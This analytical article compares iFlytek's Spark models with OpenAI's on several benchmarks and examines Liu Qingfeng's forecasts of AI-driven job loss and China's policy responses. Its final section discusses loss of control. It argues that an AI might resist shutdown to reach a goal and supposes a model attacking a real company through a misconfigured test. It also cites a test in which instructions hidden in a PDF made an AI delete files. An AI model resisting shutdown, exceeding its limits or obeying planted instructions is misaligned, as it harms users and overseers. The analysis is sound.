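The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE tested 12 Chinese models in July 2026. It gave 25% of the marks to agentic coding, in which a model writes software over many steps, and the rest to mathematics, science, following instructions, avoiding false statements and planning. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fifth with 64.4, according to 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026). The article names seven of the 12 models but not Spark, which either finished outside the top five or did not take part.

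iFlytek's best independent result came a month earlier. The education research institute of a Guangzhou newspaper gave eight models the 2026 college entrance exam, and 羊城晚报's *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026) published the results. Each model answered once, in its strongest web version, with the same prompts and the deepest thinking setting. Two experienced teachers marked the essays and worked solutions blind. In the physics track, Spark X2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first with 708 points, and ChatGPT-5.5-Pro came fifth. In the history track, Spark won outright and was the only model above 700, while ChatGPT came third.

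This does support parity in one field with a recent OpenAI model. But the scores were close, and with one attempt per question and only two markers, a rerun could easily change the order. The testers also pieced the questions together from versions circulating online and used another province's geography paper. School exams are a specialty of iFlytek's, and an exam for 18-year-olds can't show which model would do better at research or a long programming job.

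Progress by other Chinese companies doesn't show that iFlytek has caught up with OpenAI either. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the best US model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a leaderboard in March 2026, but the Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

The most careful comparisons with OpenAI come from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), and they are less favourable to iFlytek. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models in Chinese, and iFlytek's Spark 4.0 Ultra tied for 28th. They wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training, and 38 postgraduates graded the responses.

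In October 2025 the same team published harder tests in *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告*. One set of questions required models to combine text with images, and 29 postgraduates graded the answers in random order. The other set came from mathematics olympiads, and three graders from olympiad training teams marked the answers. HKU Business School (2025) concluded that US models generally led. The table compares Spark with GPT-4o and with GPT-5 in its automatic mode, in which the model sets its own reasoning time.

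| HKU test | Spark 4.0 Ultra | GPT-4o | GPT-5 (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Chinese | 77.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Text with images | 68 | 84 | 85 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 12 | 12 | 22 |

With its thinking mode switched on, GPT-5 reached 91 on text with images and 48 on the olympiad problems.

These results don't refute the June 2024 claim, because the team didn't test GPT-4 Turbo. Spark also equalled GPT-4o on the olympiad problems and beat it by 71 to 65 on questions about school and university subjects, which fits its later exam result. But it trailed GPT-4o overall in Chinese, where Liu had claimed a lead over OpenAI's older model two years earlier.

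The scores also show that a figure like "95% of GPT-5" means little unless readers know which tests were used. Spark 4.0 Ultra earned about 85% of GPT-5's score on ordinary reasoning, 80% on text with images and 55% on olympiad mathematics. A company can get close to 100% by averaging mostly easy tests.

The HKU team did not test Spark X1, the model that iFlytek had compared with o1 and o3, so its results are not direct evidence for or against those claims. A fairer comparison would have tested X1 against OpenAI's reasoning models. X2.6, released in October 2026, is too new to have been included in any of these tests.

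Spark did well in some early rankings of Chinese models. In August 2023, a research centre at the state news agency Xinhua ranked it first, as Ma (2023) reported in *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models*. That ranking did not establish how Spark compared with OpenAI's models.

### Chinese chips, schools and clinics

Liu prefers two other measures, one of which is whether a company trained its model on Chinese chips. At the October 2026 launch he added that the resulting model should stand comparison with the best in the world, according to 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026). This is a reasonable standard for iFlytek, which can't freely buy US chips, and a buyer worried about sanctions might sensibly accept a weaker model for a secure supply. But training on slower chips isn't evidence that Spark has caught up, though it could explain why Spark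 might be behind.

Liu's other measure is performance in real schools and clinics. 澎湃新闻 reports that more than 14,000 teachers gave iFlytek's teaching assistant an average satisfaction score of 4.7, against 4.0 for the best competitor. 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026) reports that the company's marking machines have saved teachers over 14 million hours and that its health app has answered more than 220 million queries.

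Liu is right that general rankings miss something, because a model that saves a teacher an evening of marking is more useful to that teacher than one that solves olympiad problems. But his figures mostly measure use, which also depends on price, sales staff and government contracts. The satisfaction scores are closer to a comparison, but 澎湃新闻 doesn't explain who chose the teachers or whether the same people tried the competing products. A better test would give similar schools different assistants and compare marking errors, teachers' hours and pupils' results.

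### The "second option"

Five days after the X2.6 launch, China Daily published an interview in which Liu acknowledged that the United States still led in computing infrastructure and in the ability to push models to their limits. He also granted that Alibaba's Qwen had won significant influence abroad. He said iFlytek offered developers worldwide a second option that combined its own models with Chinese computing power.

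This concession doesn't strictly contradict the launch claim, since a model can score well on public benchmarks while other companies' best models do things it can't. But it is a large concession, because Liu told National Business Daily the same week that training methods had seen no big breakthrough in the past year, and that models had improved because they were larger and had more and better data. If he is right, the US lead in computing infrastructure gives it an advantage in one of the main things that improve models. The newspaper had just noted that OpenAI published 722 pieces of mathematical research that month, all from an internal model, so a rival that matches OpenAI's public models may still be well behind what OpenAI has in-house.

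Spark only has to be good enough to be a second option, and available where American models are too expensive or politically risky. Liu told China Daily that iFlytek had 600,000 overseas developers and was cooperating on AI with more than half of the 29 countries that signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in July. In June 2024, according to Dong, iFlytek had counted just over 400,000 overseas developers building on Spark 3.5. If the two counts are comparable, the number grew by about half in 28 months, but neither count measures how many of those developers chose Spark over Qwen, another Chinese model, which anyone can download.

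## Views on jobs, reliability and loss of control

Liu expects AI to take over most of the work people do now. In October 2026 he called this a more urgent problem than the possibility of AI escaping human control.

### Insurance for displaced workers

Shortly before the March 2025 session, Liu proposed that China pilot a "special AI-unemployment insurance programme" led by the government and operated by commercial firms, according to Sun's *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?* A dedicated fund would protect the jobs most vulnerable to AI, and insurers would develop their own products. Liu also wanted free AI training for people on low incomes and an early-warning system for unemployment in manufacturing regions such as the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. Companies that use AI at scale would report how many jobs they had displaced and their plans to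 re-employ people.

Sun says who would run the scheme, but not where the fund's money would come from or how to decide that AI caused a job loss. A test for that would be hard to write. If a firm closes because a competitor has automated, its workers have arguably lost their jobs to AI, though no software replaced them. A firm cutting staff for ordinary reasons might blame AI if that led to payments. Insurers also prefer claims that arrive a few at a time, but AI could put much of an occupation out of work in the same year, so the state would probably have to cover the largest losses.

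Liu told National Business Daily on 22 October 2026 that a social safety net had been his "number one suggestion" (一号建议) at that year's Two Sessions. He said society would run into trouble without a guaranteed minimum. Neither he nor iFlytek appears to have published the suggestion's text, so it is unclear whether he was proposing insurance again, a cash benefit or something else.

In his March interview with 郑 and 杨, Liu discussed jobs but not the safety net. He recommended AI courses at every stage from school to adult education. He also wanted simpler registration, suitable tax rules and easier access to finance for one-person companies. These measures would mostly help people who can retrain or start a business, and not the people who most need a safety net because they can't do either.

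### The 10–20% forecast

Liu's October argument goes roughly like this:

1. Within perhaps five years, and at most ten, 10–20% of people may be enough to produce everything society now needs.
2. Everyone else will still need an income, so society must guarantee a minimum.
3. People also want to feel useful, so society should consider sharing out the remaining work, for example with a three-day week and four-hour days.
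4. Society should also define new kinds of work and pay for them. Liu's examples are exercising every day and singing well.

Liu thinks China may have the best chance in the world of managing this change because of how it governs society.

Three four-hour days make a 12-hour week, 30% of a 40-hour one. If Liu meant that 10–20% of today's workers could do the necessary work, sharing it equally among all workers would take each of them only four to eight hours a week. If he meant 10–20% of the whole population, roughly half of whom have jobs, each worker would need to work eight to 16 hours, which fits his proposal quite well. For workers to keep their present incomes on a 12-hour week, hourly pay would have to more than triple. The economy could afford that if machines kept up production, but the owners of the machines would not necessarily share the proceeds.

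The first premise is the most doubtful. Making the same output with 10–20% of the labour means each worker produces five to ten times as much. Productivity would have to grow by about 17% a year in the mildest version, a fivefold rise over ten years, and by about 58% a year in the most extreme, a tenfold rise over five years. China's economy has recently grown by about 5% a year.

Current employment figures show nothing on this scale. China's urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2% in 2025, according to *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026). The editorial *21社论丨推动实现就业友好型人工智能发展路径* (2026), reprinted by 东方财富网, says the shock has not yet fully appeared in China. Yicai's editorial *先立后破，为人工智能应用破局营造可控边界* (2026) says programmers have not been replaced on a large scale, even though software was one of the first industries that AI disrupted. But it gives no figures,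 and an average unemployment rate can hide higher unemployment among particular groups.

Young people entering office work may be one such group. Zhu Yonghua (2026), in *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”*, summarises a ShanghaiTech University study of hundreds of millions of job advertisements. The researchers found that AI mostly rearranged the tasks within occupations rather than eliminating them. When it took over basic coding, for instance, designing systems and handling failures became more valuable. The pressure fell on entry-level jobs paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, with duties such as entering documents and sending routine messages. Newcomers used to learn on these jobs, so losing them could do lasting harm even if total employment does not fall.

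Some figures on job replacement don't distinguish between what AI can do and what employers have done. Yuan Zhenshan's *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (2026) cites a Tsinghua University report that puts AI's replacement rate at 92% for legal document assistants and 87% for junior programmers. These rates presumably describe tasks that AI could do, since AI hasn't replaced 87% of junior programmers. Yuan also reports that robots now do 90% of the former manual work at a Beijing sorting centre run by the retailer JD.com. This figure describes actual adoption, but only at one site in an industry well suited to robots.

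*人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a 2026 research review by Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, found that AI's effects on inequality depend on whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces or assists, what skills workers have and how firms reorganise. PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表*, a study of more than a billion job advertisements, found that the firms with the largest productivity gains also raised pay and hired more people. PwC is a consultancy with an interest in promoting AI, and successful firms may be able to afford both more AI and more staff. Still, a firm that becomes more productive doesn't necessarily employ fewer people.

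Liu's forecast is about the labour needed to produce "what we now need", and people tend to want more as they get richer. Even if he is right about production, it doesn't follow that 80–90% of people will be out of work. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, fitted an economic model to US data and found that AI would triple productivity and reduce employment by 23%, with half of that loss within five years. If productivity triples, a third of today's labour can produce today's output, yet in the model more than three quarters of the jobs survive. A 23% fall in employment would still be a very serious crisis.

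In Liu's favour, AI has repeatedly progressed faster than expected. He told National Business Daily that people hadn't foreseen AI solving hundreds of mathematical research problems so soon. But automating a country's farms, factories and deliveries requires building and installing machines, whereas a proof only has to be found and checked. In March, Liu told 郑 and 杨 that robots were getting better at controlling their movements but still needed to improve at understanding their surroundings and carrying out tasks. Five years is very little time to solve those problems and then replace most of the workforce.

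### Ma Yide's proposal and the State Council's opinion

Ma Yide, an NPC deputy and law dean, proposed a more detailed plan at the 2026 Two Sessions. He argued that the government had concentrated on creating new occupations and done too little to prevent job losses, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*. Ma worried about people in their thirties and forties, whose skills are losing value long before they can retire. He also doubted that displaced workers could still move into services, because chatbots are entering customer service and driverless vehicles threaten delivery jobs.

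On 23 October 2026, the day after Liu's interview, the State Council's General Office published an opinion (a policy document with instructions for ministries and local governments) on AI and employment. Yicai's *拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* includes the full text.

| | Liu, 2025 | Ma Yide, 2026 | State Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | New AI-unemployment insurance | Longer benefits; living allowance during retraining | Existing unemployment benefits; training and job placement |
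| Who pays | A dedicated fund, source unspecified | Possibly a levy or higher contributions from firms that gain from AI | No new levy |
| Who qualifies | People in vulnerable jobs, undefined | Those who meet a new test for "technology-driven unemployment" | Those who meet existing rules |
| Employers' duties | Report displaced jobs and re-employment plans | Assess effects beforehand; fund retraining if a project causes a net loss of jobs | Voluntary "buffer period" with notice and help finding work |
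| Warning of job losses | Early warning in manufacturing regions | Assessments modelled on environmental ones | Monitoring; assessments for some high-risk projects |

The State Council requires an employment risk assessment when officials review AI projects that could cause large job losses in fields where the state controls market entry. In other fields, officials assess projects as circumstances require. They are to promote AI first in dangerous jobs and jobs short of workers, and to control its "scope, intensity and pace" in labour-intensive industries. If they follow this guidance, adoption will be slower than the technology allows, making Liu's five-year forecast less likely to come true.

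The opinion overlaps with Liu's 2025 suggestion on training and early warning, but there is no good evidence that he influenced it. The General Office dated the opinion 16 October, six days before Liu's interview. The State Council had already called for stronger assessment of employment risks in its August 2025 AI Plus plan, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. The Party's Central Committee called for better employment impact assessments that October, China Policy reports, and by January 2026 the labour ministry was drafting a document on AI and jobs. The government's 2026–2030 employment plan then required officials to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys, according to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national*.

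Liu's 2025 suggestion came before all of these steps, so it may have helped, but Sun describes him as joining a "chorus" of similar calls. The State Council adopted neither of his most distinctive ideas, the special insurance and the shorter week. Zhu Yanran (2026) reports in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* that on 3 November an NDRC official promised basic social security for everyone. Like Liu, the official used the word 兜底 ("to provide a floor"), but the term is standard in Chinese social policy.

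All three plans leave most of the funding problem unsolved. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, point out that pension contributions depend on wages and could fall short if profits grow faster than wages. They suggest studying an "agent social-security tax" on companies that replace workers on a large scale, based on profits, value added and the wage bill. If Liu's forecast came true, wages could no longer fund most of the welfare system, so his safety net would need a tax like this. A levy like theirs or Ma's would probably cost iFlytek or its customers money, and Liu doesn't appear to have proposed one.

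### Reliability and human review

Hallucination, when a model presents a false statement as fact, was among the subjects of Liu's 2025 suggestions. He sets out his more recent thinking on reliability in *在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新* (2026), an article credited to People's Daily and dated 2 November. Developers, he argues, should build the answers to four questions into their products and procedures:

- Which data may the AI use?
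- Which operations need confirmation?
- Which judgements must a professional review?
- How can people trace the cause when something goes wrong?

Liu says that in clinics using iFlytek's medical assistant, the AI suggests possible diagnoses and warns of risks, and the doctor makes the final judgement. In schools, AI can mark homework and analyse mistakes, provided its explanations are accurate, the content suits the pupils and their data stays protected.

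These safeguards limit the damage from a wrong answer more than they prevent one. Deng Zhonghan, a chip engineer and CPPCC member, gave a reason for needing them in comments printed on the same newspaper page as Liu's March interview. He said today's AI picks the statistically most likely answer without truly understanding logic or physical laws, and that the remaining uncertainty could be fatal in critical tasks. He wondered whether AI could ever take full responsibility for such work. If Deng is right, better models will make fewer mistakes, but people will still have to check their answers.

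Checking can easily become a formality. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun argue that clicking "confirm" isn't effective review. They want reviewers who are competent to judge for themselves, able to take over at any time and responsible for the result. A village doctor with a long queue may meet none of these conditions, especially after hearing that the software performs at "expert level", as the March interview describes iFlytek's medical models. Tracing an error helps prevent the next one but may come too late for the patient. Liu's article would be more persuasive if it included figures on how often doctors overrule the assistant and how often they are right when they do.

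Human review also takes labour, which makes Liu's employment forecast harder to achieve. If a doctor must confirm every diagnosis, the doctor's time limits how much work AI can save. Reviewers need years of practice, and many would normally start in junior jobs, which are under the most pressure from AI. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun recommend that critical professions keep training people to do the work by hand.

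### Self-awareness and control

Liu told National Business Daily that AI has no real self-awareness and that fears of "complete loss of control" have no basis at present. He said systems that seem to rewrite their own code are following human instructions in a restricted environment, within limits that people set. Robots can imitate emotions, but he sees no algorithm that could support genuine self-awareness. He didn't rule out that self-awareness might emerge later, perhaps from making models ever larger, or that AI might one day escape control.

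In this argument, Liu conflates self-awareness, autonomy and loss of control. He seems to use "self-awareness" to mean having a mind that is aware of itself. Autonomy means carrying out many steps without new instructions, and loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. An autopilot has some autonomy and presumably no self-awareness. In 1988 the Morris worm, a simple self-copying program, spread between computers much faster than its author had intended, and nobody thinks it was conscious.

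An AI system could resist being switched off without caring about its own survival. If being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal, avoiding that is a useful step, whatever the goal is. Self-awareness might create further dangers, such as a wish for freedom, but its absence is weak evidence of safety. More useful evidence would be whether AI systems stay within their limits when breaking them would help complete a task.

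Limits can also fail because people set them up badly. If testers ask a model to break into computers in a simulation, but a configuration mistake leaves it connected to the internet, the model could attack a real company while following its instructions. It could do this without self-awareness if it were autonomous enough to keep going and not cautious enough to stop when its surroundings looked real.

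Liu could fairly answer that in such a case people would have set the task and made the mistake, and that they could still switch the model off. Such an accident would fall well short of complete loss of control. But the limits people build can differ from the ones they intend, so the fact that people define the limits isn't very reassuring.

Agents can also do more than their users want in everyday settings. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun warn that an agent with overly broad permissions may act before its user knows what is happening. In a controlled test published in 2024, a security researcher hid instructions in a PDF and got an AI to delete system files. Wang and Wu recommend an emergency stop and separate permissions for reading information and acting on it. Liu similarly calls for confirmation and review.

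Liu takes deliberate misuse seriously. He told National Business Daily that if a very powerful model's applications were unrestricted, someone could use it to hack systems or steal a bank's secrets, and that governance had to keep up. But his main claim is that the effect on jobs will be more pressing than self-awareness or loss of control. That is a reasonable view for someone who expects mass displacement within a decade. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun lend it some support. They criticise a safety pledge that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 for concentrating on risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats and leaving out employment and income.

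But they want governments to deal with both problems at once, and Liu's forecast supports doing so. If 10–20% of people could produce everything society now needs, AI would be running much of the farming, manufacturing and transport that everyone depends on, with far fewer people to notice a fault or take over. Losing control of it would be much more dangerous than it is today. On Liu's timetable, engineers and regulators would have only five to ten years to learn how to prevent that.
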